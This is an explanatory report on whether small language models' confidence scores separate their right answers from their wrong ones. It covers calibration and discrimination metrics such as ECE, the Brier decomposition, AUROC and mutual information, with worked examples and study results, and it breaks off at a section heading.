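# Calibration or uniform caution: whether small language models track what they know, and what model size changes

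## What does it mean for a language model to know how likely it is to be right?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. At each step, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The same question normally gets the same answer if the software always picks the most probable token, but answers can vary if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that developers set by training the model on large amounts of text and then, usually, training it further to follow instructions.

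Nothing in this procedure marks an answer as true or false, and the model writes a wrong date as fluently as a right one. Anyone who relies on the answer therefore also wants to know how likely it is to be right. When researchers say that a model "knows" this, they mean that some number obtainable from the model tends to be higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, which can be tested. They call such a number confidence, without implying that the model is aware of anything.

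### Ways of reading a model's confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it writes in reply is its stated confidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked for the letter of a multiple-choice option and a whole-number confidence score in a single reply. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model first answers, then gets the question back with its own full response and a request for a score from 0 to 100. Both procedures need only text, so they work with any chat system. But the score is itself generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the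 scores, but only comparing them with the right answers can show whether they carry information.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, without asking the model how confident it is. For a multiple-choice question, this can be the probability of a single letter. A longer answer has many tokens, and multiplying their probabilities would penalise it merely for being long, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, a kind of average that removes the effect of length. Wording is a further problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" can be the same answer. The model divides its probability among all such variants, so a low probability for one phrasing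 may reflect the number of alternatives rather than doubt about the fact.

The same researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way around this problem called P(True). They show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability the model assigns to "true". The reply is one token, however long the original answer was. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) computes the score by dividing the probability of the affirmative option by the combined probability of the two options. P(True) requires one more run of the model and access to its probabilities.

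Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times, with random sampling turned on, and count how often it gives the same answer. This method doesn't require the model's probabilities or a question about its confidence. The intuition, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers. Each repetition requires more computation, and a stable answer can still be wrong. A model whose training text was full of a popular misconception may repeat it every time.

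Finally, a model can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Coverage is the share of questions it does answer. *Second Guess* (2026) notes that in fields such as healthcare, a wrong answer often does more harm than no answer. But abstention is a coarse measure of confidence, because it gives only a yes or no for each question. It also depends on the model's threshold, which is how much confidence it needs before it answers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a statistical model to one language model's abstentions and estimated its threshold at about 39% when the prompt didn't set one. A model that begins to decline more often may have lower confidence, a higher threshold, or both.

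The company that runs a model determines which of these signals outsiders can use. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned token probabilities in version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the interface to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for them with an error. For these systems, outsiders can use only stated confidence, repeated answers and abstention. When a small model's parameters are available to download, anyone can also read all its probabilities and internal activations, so a comparison of small models with the most capable ones can easily become a comparison of two different signals.

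A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has no well-defined answer probability until it commits to an answer, and by then the signal has saturated. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore cuts the reasoning off at 90% of its length and measures the signal there. A probability taken after the reasoning is also conditional on that reasoning, so it can't measure how uncertain the model was beforehand, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) states explicitly.

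The signals can disagree because they measure different things. A stated confidence of 80% is a claim about how likely the answer is to be correct, while a token probability of 0.8 measures how expected the answer's words were given the preceding text. Token probability can therefore change a great deal when that text changes. Kim and Kang tested this on five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which had asked for a best guess and a probability. The ranking of the answers also changed, so the prompt did more than rescale the scores. A report that a model's confidence fell is hard to interpret without knowing which signal fell and under which prompt.

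### Calibration and discrimination

The terms for judging such numbers come largely from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid called a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, about 30% of the events to which he gives a 30% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Dawid added that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day would pass this test.

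Suppose it rains on 90 days out of 300. One forecaster says 30% every morning. Another looks at the sky and says 80% on 100 of the days, of which 80 turn out wet, and 5% on the other 200, of which 10 turn out wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, since each forecast matches how often it rains on the days it is given. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) assigns a loss of 0.1 to carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 to going without one in the rain. With those losses, it is best to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. A listener who trusts the first forecaster carries it every day, including 210 dry days, and loses 21 in total. A listener who trusts the second carries it on 100 days, 20 of them dry, and gets wet on 10 of the others, for a total loss of 11. The first listener loses more because a constant forecast of 30%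 doesn't help tell one day from another.

She lacks discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, whatever their average level. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, divide forecasting into sorting the days into groups and labelling each group with a probability. Calibration concerns the labels and discrimination the sorting, and either can be good while the other is bad. In their example, it rains every other day. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain daily has the correct label but hasn't sorted the days at all. Someone who says 75% on each wet day and 25% on each dry day has sorted them perfectly but used the wrong labels. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can easily correct the labels by looking up how often it rained when the forecast was 75% and substituting that figure, but relabelling can't fix a failure to sort.

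For a language model, questions take the place of days, and right answers take the place of rain. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. Shen notes that calibration gives a confidence score its meaning but does not make the score separate right answers from wrong ones.

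### What a fall in confidence can mean

A model that answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and writes "90%" beside every answer is overconfident. If someone then changes its instructions or trains it further, and its average confidence drops to 60% while its answers stay the same, the drop could have happened in two quite different ways.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It could write "60%" beside every answer, like a forecaster who repeats the yearly average every day. Or it could write "90%" beside 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and "30%" beside the other 50, of which 15 are right. Average confidence is the same in both cases, and calibration is perfect, but only the second set of ratings shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

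This report calls the first kind of change a uniform shift. The new confidence depends only on the old confidence, so no answer overtakes another in the ranking. When the shift is downward, the model has become more cautious about everything. If the model has instead become better at telling its weak answers from its strong ones, the ranking must improve. A uniform shift can lower confidence more for some answers than for others. If the model had originally written "95%" beside the stronger 50 answers and "85%" beside the weaker 50, the fall to 90% and 30% would also be a uniform shift. The model would already have separated the two groups before the change, so the wider gap would not be a gain in self-knowledge, though it would look like one. A user who had noticed the original pattern could have distrusted any answer below 90%.

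Both readings can be true of the same model, which may have a real signal about its errors even if a new instruction changes only its general level of confidence. Abstention is ambiguous in the same way. If a model already ranks its answers well, raising the confidence threshold for answering will make it withhold more answers, most of them wrong, even though it has learned nothing new about them.

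Even a good ranking may not show that a model tracks its own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly, and noted that such a model could be learning how hard the question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself.

The difference between caution and selection matters most when a model works alone. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that run on a laptop, a phone or an organisation's own server. Hard questions are usually passed to a larger model in the cloud, but a hospital may not be free to send patient records there, a lawyer may need a client's consent, and a phone may have no connection. Vendor contracts can cover sensitive data, but they require legal review, technical staff and a budget that many organisations lack. Letting the small model reason for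 longer helps it answer some hard questions, but this takes time. In the paper's tests, a model of 4 billion parameters took 81 seconds per medical exam question on data-centre hardware. The questions the model still cannot answer have to go to a person, and only the model's own confidence is available to identify them.

Suppose the two imaginary models are in that position, and any answer with confidence below 70% goes to a doctor. The uniformly cautious model sends all 100 questions, so it saves the doctor no work. If the cut-off is lowered to 50%, it sends none, and all 40 wrong answers get through. Any other cut-off would also send either all the questions or none. With the 70% cut-off, the selective model sends 50 questions, including 35 of the 40 it gets wrong, and answers the other 50 with five errors. The two models would look equally good on a calibration score alone.

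### Small, large and frontier models

Size means the number of parameters, and a small model here has up to about 14 billion. Researchers draw the line in different places, and *Second Guess* puts it at "typically fewer than 10 billion", but 14 billion is a reasonable limit for a machine that one person owns. Shen ran compressed versions of eleven models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a single laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Phones and ordinary laptops can run models with a few billion. A large model is one above the 14-billion limit whose size is public, such as the 72-billion-parameter model that Kim and Kang used as a check. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at the time of a study, and its developer usually keeps its size secret. The label goes out of date quickly. Kapikiran and colleagues use GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, as their frontier model in a 2026 paper,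 although stronger models existed by then.

Their choice of models also shows why the effect of size is hard to isolate. They compare models of 3 billion parameters and upwards, each from a different family, to avoid confounding scale with training procedure. But with one model per family, every change in size is also a change in training data and method, so the two are completely confounded. Comparing several sizes within one family is better, but accuracy is still a confounder. It rose with size in all three families that Shen tested, and a change in accuracy can change calibration even if the model is no better at recognizing which of its answers are right. For example, a model that writes "90%" beside every answer is badly calibrated if half its answers are right and perfectly calibrated if nine in ten are, but in both cases its confidence scores are useless for deciding which answers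 to check.

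## How can a general drop in confidence be told apart from better self-knowledge?

Suppose again that a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. A new prompt or further training then lowers its average confidence to 0.60 without changing the answers.

In outcome A, the model now gives a confidence of 0.60 to all 100 answers. In outcome B, it gives 0.80 to 60 answers, 48 of them right, and 0.30 to the other 40, 12 of them right. Whether a researcher can tell these outcomes apart depends on the score she computes.

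### Calibration error and the Brier score

The usual choice is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, she sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups of equal width. For each group, she takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and then averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |aₖ − pₖ|

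N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, aₖ is the share of that group that is right, and pₖ is its average confidence. Before the change, all 100 answers are in one group, and ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. ECE falls to 0 in both outcomes. In outcome A, 60% of the answers given 0.60 confidence are right. In outcome B, 48 of the 60 answers given 0.80 confidence are right (80%), as are 12 of the 40 given 0.30 (30%).

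ECE can even favour the less useful model. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines one model that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, so its ECE is 0. Another is right 80% of the time and gives 95% confidence to every right answer and 60% to every wrong one. Its ECE is 0.16, although discarding the answers marked 60% removes every error.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does respond to the difference between A and B. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

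Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. Before the change, each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. The score falls to 0.24 in outcome A and 0.18 in outcome B. The improvement in outcome A is large, even though the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before. A lower Brier score is therefore not enough to show better self-knowledge, and the researcher needs to know which part of the score fell.

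In 1973, Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes them this way, with each group now holding the answers that have exactly the same confidence:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · (aₖ − ā)²

uncertainty = ā · (1 − ā)

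The symbol ā is the share of all answers that are right, 0.60 in the example. Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between scores. Suppose we replace each confidence value with the share of answers at that value that were right. Reliability is how much this correction lowers the Brier score, so 0 is the best possible reliability, despite the name. Resolution is how much lower the Brier score is with the corrected values than with ā for every answer. Uncertainty is the score for giving ā every time, and it depends only on the model's accuracy.

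In the example, uncertainty is 0.24 throughout. Before the change, reliability is 0.09 and resolution is 0. Reliability falls to 0 in both outcomes. Resolution stays at 0 in outcome A but rises to 0.06 in outcome B, and that rise is the gain in self-knowledge. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that a similar split exists for every proper score, meaning one on which a forecaster expects to do best by giving her true beliefs. It also proves that being better informed improves the resolution part. As Zhu and Ebert note, relabelling a forecaster's probabilities can improve only reliability.

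Resolution can reach its highest possible value even if the confidence values are random. Token probabilities rarely repeat, so each of the 100 answers may have its own value and form its own group. Every aₖ is then 0 or 1, and resolution is at its maximum of 0.24. Researchers avoid this by grouping nearby values, but Siegert notes that the three parts then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

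### Scores for discrimination

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones gives 2,400 pairs. In outcome B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,344 pairs, the wrong answer does in 144, and the two are tied in 912. AUROC is therefore (1,344 + 456) / 2,400 = 0.75. In outcome A every pair is tied, so AUROC is 0.50, as it was before the change.

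| | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outcome A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outcome B | 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has separate measures for discrimination and caution. Suppose a user accepts every answer with a confidence of at least 0.70. The hit rate H is the share of right answers she accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c, are then:

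d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(FA))

A higher d′ means better separation. The neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* explains that a positive c means a tendency to answer "no", which here means rejecting answers. In outcome B, H is 48/60 = 0.80 and FA is 12/40 = 0.30, so d′ is 1.37 and c is −0.16.

Before the change, the user accepts everything, so both rates are 1 and z is infinite. The standard remedy adds half an answer to each count. With that correction, c rises from −2.33 to +2.33 in outcome A, where she rejects everything, while sensitivity stays close to zero, as expected from a pure increase in caution. Sensitivity is 0.15 before the change and −0.15 after it, rather than exactly zero, because the correction is applied to unequal numbers of right and wrong answers.

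However, d′ measured at a single cutoff can mislead. The theory predicts that z(H) plotted against z(FA) for many cutoffs forms a straight line, with a slope of 1 if confidence varies equally among right and wrong answers. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, measured slopes of 0.52 to 0.84 for the token probabilities of three small models. Suppose the line is z(H) = 1 + 0.6 · z(FA). At a cutoff that lets through half the wrong answers, d′ is 1.0. At a stricter cutoff that lets through 16% of them, d′ is 1.4. The model appears to have become more sensitive, although only the cutoff has moved. AUROC avoids this problem because it covers all cutoffs.

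### Changes that leave the ranking alone

AUROC can distinguish a uniform shift in confidence from a gain in discrimination because a uniform shift doesn't change it. Shen proves this for any strictly increasing change, meaning one that preserves the order of confidence values and keeps equal values equal.

The rule g changes an answer's confidence from p to g(p). In any pair of one right and one wrong answer, whichever had the higher confidence before still does, and ties remain ties. Each pair therefore contributes the same amount to AUROC as before, so AUROC can't change.

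The same reasoning applies to abstention. If a user keeps the answers at or above some cutoff on the new scale, she could have kept the same answers on the old scale by setting the cutoff at the lowest old confidence among them, because the ranking hasn't changed. Likewise, a cutoff of g(p) on the new scale keeps the same answers as a cutoff of p on the old one. Coverage and the error rate depend only on which answers she keeps, so the same combinations are available before and after the change. In outcome B, she can keep all the answers with 40% errors, or 60 of them with 20% errors. Changing 0.80 and 0.30 to 0.95 and 0.85 would leave her with the same two choices.

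Temperature scaling is a common correction of this kind. It converts a confidence p to its log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by a positive number T, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by T = 5.4 gives 0.41, which converts back to a confidence of 0.60. Choosing T after the fact can therefore turn the original model into outcome A, but no value of T can produce outcome B.

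Temperature scaling cannot calibrate every model. Suppose the model had got only 40% of the questions right while giving 0.90 every time. Any confidence above one half has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive T keeps them positive, so the new confidence is still above one half. Average confidence therefore stays above 0.50 while accuracy is 0.40. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall averages but not in a sum of absolute gaps. ECE therefore stays above 0.10 for any T. In general, if every confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, ECE is always more than one half minus accuracy. Shen found models whose ECE after temperature scaling was almost exactly at this minimum, including one with an accuracy of 22.4%, for which the best temperature left an ECE of 0.283 against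 a theoretical minimum of 0.276.

This failure comes from a limit of the formula and isn't evidence about the model's self-knowledge. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. Adding −2.6 to the log-odds of 0.90 gives 0.40, which calibrates this model perfectly. As long as the multiplier is positive, Platt scaling also preserves the ranking, so AUROC stays at 0.50.

### Why a uniform shift can produce true calibration

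The calibration in outcome A is real. The model gives 0.60 and is right 60% of the time, so its stated confidence correctly shows how far to trust its answers on average. A uniform shift can also lead to outcome B if the model had already ranked its answers, giving 0.95 to the 60 stronger ones and 0.85 to the 40 weaker ones.

For this to work exactly, answers with higher confidence must also be right more often. If the answers at 0.85 had been right more often than those at 0.95, no order-preserving change could have made both numbers correct. Isotonic regression handles such cases by merging neighbouring values, so the correction is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing. It can therefore change AUROC, and it leaves fewer possible cutoffs. Shen's models used about 20 distinct confidence values on average, which isotonic regression reduced to about five.

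When a model gives every answer the same confidence, its calibration also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a new set has 20 questions of the stronger kind and 80 of the weaker kind, and the model is right on 80% and 30% of them as before, so it gets 40 right in total. In outcome A, it still gives 0.60 to everything, and ECE rises to 0.20. In outcome B, its average confidence falls to 0.40 without any adjustment, and ECE remains 0. The corrections that researchers fit in practice also depend on the questions. Shen's best temperature for one 7-billion-parameter model was 0.97 on school science questions and 8.94 on questions about popular misconceptions.

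### Four ways for confidence to fall

A model can reach outcome A or outcome B in more than one way. Knowing what kind of question each answer belongs to helps tell these ways apart. Suppose the 100 questions come from history and medicine. The table shows four changes that each end with an average confidence of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.

| Change | Confidence before | Confidence after | AUROC, all questions | AUROC within each subject |
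|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform shift | 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.80 or 0.30 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 0.75 |
| Collapse to one value | 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Shift by kind of question | 0.90 | 0.80 for history, 0.30 for medicine | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| New item-level information | 0.90 | 0.80 or 0.30 in both subjects | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.75 |

In a collapse, the model stops making a distinction it used to make, and a researcher who looks only at ECE mistakes this for a success. In the original example, confidence was 0.90 everywhere, so the model wasn't making any distinction to begin with, and its move to outcome A counts as a uniform shift.

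A model that adjusts its confidence by topic is easy to mistake for one that can tell which of its individual answers are right. Suppose a model gets 48 of 60 history questions and 12 of 40 medical questions right. If it learns to give every history answer a confidence of 0.80 and every medical answer 0.30, its scores will be exactly those of outcome B. This change is useful, since a hospital should know that the model is weak on medicine. But all 40 medical answers have the same confidence, so a doctor can't tell which 12 are right.

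With new item-level information, the model can tell which of its answers within a subject are more likely to be right. Suppose instead that each subject has 50 questions. In each, the model gives 30 answers a confidence of 0.80 and gets 24 of them right, and it gives the other 20 a confidence of 0.30 and gets 6 right. The totals again match outcome B, but now the doctor can use the confidence to choose among the medical answers.

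A uniform shift in confidence, a shift that differs by kind of answer, and new information can all produce outcome B, so a researcher can't tell which one happened from scores taken only after the change. She needs the model's confidence in the same answers before and after, and must compare answers within each kind. If several of these changes occur together, a regression on the before-and-after pairs can estimate how much each one contributed.

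The distinction between kinds of question and individual items also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the questions. A model may give lower confidence to questions about drug doses, or to any question that contains a rare name. If she has only labelled the questions "history" and "medicine", either pattern will look like item-level information. A claim that a model has gained item-level information therefore means only that the gain goes beyond the kinds of question she checked.

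### Opposite errors that cancel

Calibration errors on different kinds of question can also cancel out in an overall score. Suppose a model assigns 0.60 confidence to each of 50 history answers and 50 medical answers, and gets 45 of the history answers and 15 of the medical ones right. ECE over all 100 answers is 0 because 60% are correct, but the model is underconfident by 0.30 on history and overconfident by 0.30 on medicine.

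Splitting the questions by subject would reveal this, but the division that matters may not match any label in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a way to look for it without labels. They define a miscalibration field, which is the average difference between outcome and confidence for a given input:

δ(x) = E[Y − f(X) | X = x]

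Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and f(X) is the model's confidence. The model is overconfident on an input when δ is negative and underconfident when δ is positive. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it gives little information about δ. The researchers therefore train a small network that places questions with similar errors close together, then average Y − f(X) over each question's neighbours. A training penalty keeps the network from isolating individual questions, which would fit noise.

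They applied the method to twelve models that had not been trained to follow instructions, on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse of the two regions they found, one overconfident and one underconfident, had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the global figure, and this region held 41% of the test questions on average. They measured this on questions that the network had not seen in training. It is not yet known whether the same pattern holds for chat models, which tend to use a narrower range of confidence.

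Temperature scaling and isotonic regression lowered the overall error in these tests, but often worsened calibration on questions where it had been good. This is expected because both methods adjust answers with the same confidence by the same amount. A correction based on δ can raise confidence in one such answer and lower it in another. It changes the ranking of answers and can raise AUROC, though much of the gain may again come from knowing the kind of question.

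### When most answers get the same number

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they use few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models, including the frontier models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that each model's three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its responses. No model used more than 28 different values. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of the questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

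Answers in a block that share the same confidence number can't be ranked against each other. Each tied pair of a right and a wrong answer counts as one half in AUROC, which pulls the score towards 0.50. In outcome B, 912 of the 2,400 pairs are tied. Ties also limit abstention, because a user must keep or withhold the whole block. In outcome B, a user who wants to withhold only the ten weakest answers cannot identify them.

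Rounding can also make it hard to tell a uniform shift from a collapse. If a prompt for caution makes a model replace both 95 and 90 with 70, the new confidence depends only on the old one, but answers that had different scores are now tied, and AUROC can fall. Changing the confidence scale may have similar effects, so the scale has to stay the same before and after. If ties disappear and AUROC rises, the model may only have started to state a distinction that its token probabilities already contained. To check for this, the researcher has to measure both stated confidence and token probabilities.

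### When the answers change as well

The ranking proof assumes that the answers themselves don't change, but they can change with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. Sampling temperature resembles temperature scaling mathematically, since it divides the model's raw token scores by a number before converting them to probabilities. If it affected only caution, like the rewards psychologists use to make people more or less willing to say "yes", changing it would move c and leave sensitivity alone.

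Cacioli registered this prediction in advance and tested it on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, with 168,000 answers in total. The criterion moved, but AUROC also rose, by 0.071 to 0.146, while the models became less accurate. One fell from 59.2% correct to 33.6%. The models hadn't gained any knowledge. A higher temperature leads to different answers, and the token probabilities of right and wrong answers spread further apart. Each model was therefore scored on a new set of answers at each temperature, whereas a person in a perception experiment judges the same picture whatever the rewards.

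The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A human check found that the automatic scorer had marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong, mostly because they were wordy or used a name missing from the answer list. After improving the scorer and adding a fourth model, Cacioli found that the information in confidence barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for three of the four models, although accuracy still fell. The safest way to tell caution from self-knowledge is to keep the answers fixed and measure only how confidence in them changes.

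### Allowing for accuracy

AUROC is also harder to compare between two models, or between one model before and after training, when accuracy differs. It doesn't depend on average confidence, but *The future of metacognition research*, a review of work on how people judge their own performance, notes that it does depend on how well they do the task. Psychologists often correct for this with a measure called meta-d′.

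The idea comes from experiments with two options, such as deciding whether a faint pattern is present. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case of a person who guesses every time. Half her answers are right by luck, so she has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. A person's sensitivity in the task, d′, therefore limits how informative their confidence can be. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives an efficiency ratio, where 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information available for the decision.

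An open question, such as who wrote a certain novel, doesn't fit this scheme. It has neither two kinds of stimulus nor two responses to choose between, so there is no d′ to divide by. Some researchers use correctness in place of the stimulus, but Cacioli points out that d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of right and wrong answers by confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. He used the ratio in an earlier version of the paper and withdrew it. Dai and Wang also compute d′ from correctness. They use it to show that models do better with a scale from 0 to 20 than with one from 0 to 100, so that result needs confirmation with another measure. Ranjan, Makwana and colleagues (2026), in *metasignal*, restrict their software for these measures to tasks with exactly two options, and warn that ratios become unstable when people use few confidence levels.

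The replacement comes from information theory. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, proposed measuring the mutual information between correctness and confidence, which is how much learning the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Cacioli divides this by the total uncertainty about correctness:

efficiency = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With 60 right answers out of 100, H(correct) is 0.971 bits. In outcome B, the uncertainty that remains once the confidence is known is 0.722 bits for answers at 0.80 and 0.881 bits for those at 0.30, an average of 0.786 bits. Knowing the confidence therefore removes 0.185 of the 0.971 bits, an efficiency of 0.19. In outcome A, efficiency is 0. The calculation doesn't require a second option or normal curves, and it works equally well for open questions and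 multiple choice.

With few answers and many confidence values, chance patterns inflate mutual information, as they do resolution. Cacioli estimates this excess by shuffling the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times, and subtracts it. The corrected measure put his four models in the same order as AUROC did. Mutual information also does not show whether higher confidence goes with more or less accurate answers, since it does not assume that confidence levels have an order, as *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency* notes. If the model in outcome B gave 0.30 to its stronger answers and 0.80 to its weaker ones, efficiency would still be 0.19, while AUROC would fall to 0.25.

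## Does a small model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

The answer depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure. On multiple-choice questions, small models' stated confidence is little help in finding their errors. Token probabilities do much better on trivia questions. Some researchers conclude that small models have information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Testing this requires measuring both kinds of confidence on the same answers, and studies that do this disagree about the size of the gap between them.

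### Stated confidence in eleven models

Shen tested eleven chat models from three families: Qwen2.5 from Alibaba, Llama 3 from Meta and Gemma 3 from Google. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options include popular misconceptions. The models gave 25,168 answers in total. Shen set aside 200 questions from each set for fitting corrections and tested the models on the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions. In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the right option always came first, so Shen shuffled the options before running the models. Otherwise, a model that always chose A would have scored 100%.

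The models' confidence barely varied. For every model on both sets, the median confidence score was between 80 and 100, even where three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) before and after Platt scaling, which raises or lowers the confidence scores without changing their order.

| Model | Science: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Misconceptions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
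|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 → 0.022 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 → 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 → 0.091 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 → 0.116 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 → 0.015 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 → 0.059 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 → 0.026 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 → 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 → 0.033 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 → 0.071 | 0.629 |
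| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 → 0.070 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 → 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 → 0.040 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 → 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 → 0.027 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 → 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 → 0.030 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 → 0.088 | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 → 0.031 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 → 0.091 | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 → 0.051 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 → 0.085 | 0.640 |

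Shen gives no margins of error for AUROC, but with this many questions, chance can move a score by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 in either direction. All eight scores for the four models below 2 billion parameters are that close to 0.50, so they give no evidence that these models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Only three of the 22 scores are above 0.60. Even at the highest, 0.655, the wrong answer gets the higher confidence in about a third of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, counting ties as half.

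Shen repeated the misconception test on three models with a reworded prompt, and their AUROCs were between 0.54 and 0.58. Qwen2.5-14B had scored 0.629 with the original prompt, so part of its advantage depended on the wording.

### A well-calibrated model that is guessing

A uniform shift in confidence made Gemma3-1B well calibrated by the usual measure, but it didn't help separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model got 25.5% of the science questions right, about the same as guessing among four options, and its ECE of 0.687 implies an average confidence of about 0.94. Platt scaling lowered nearly all of its scores to around 0.25, and ECE fell to 0.030. Its AUROC stayed at 0.516, close to the chance level of 0.5.

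The new scores are accurate, since a guess among four options has about a 25% chance of being right. But a model that only guesses has no information that separates its right guesses from its wrong ones, so its AUROC is weak evidence that small models lack self-knowledge.

Llama3.2-3B is a better test because it got 63.5% of the science questions right, so it must have learned many of the answers. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.240 to 0.040, but its AUROC was only 0.533. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% right, and its AUROC was 0.509. Both models' stated confidence hardly separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

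### Which models could work alone?

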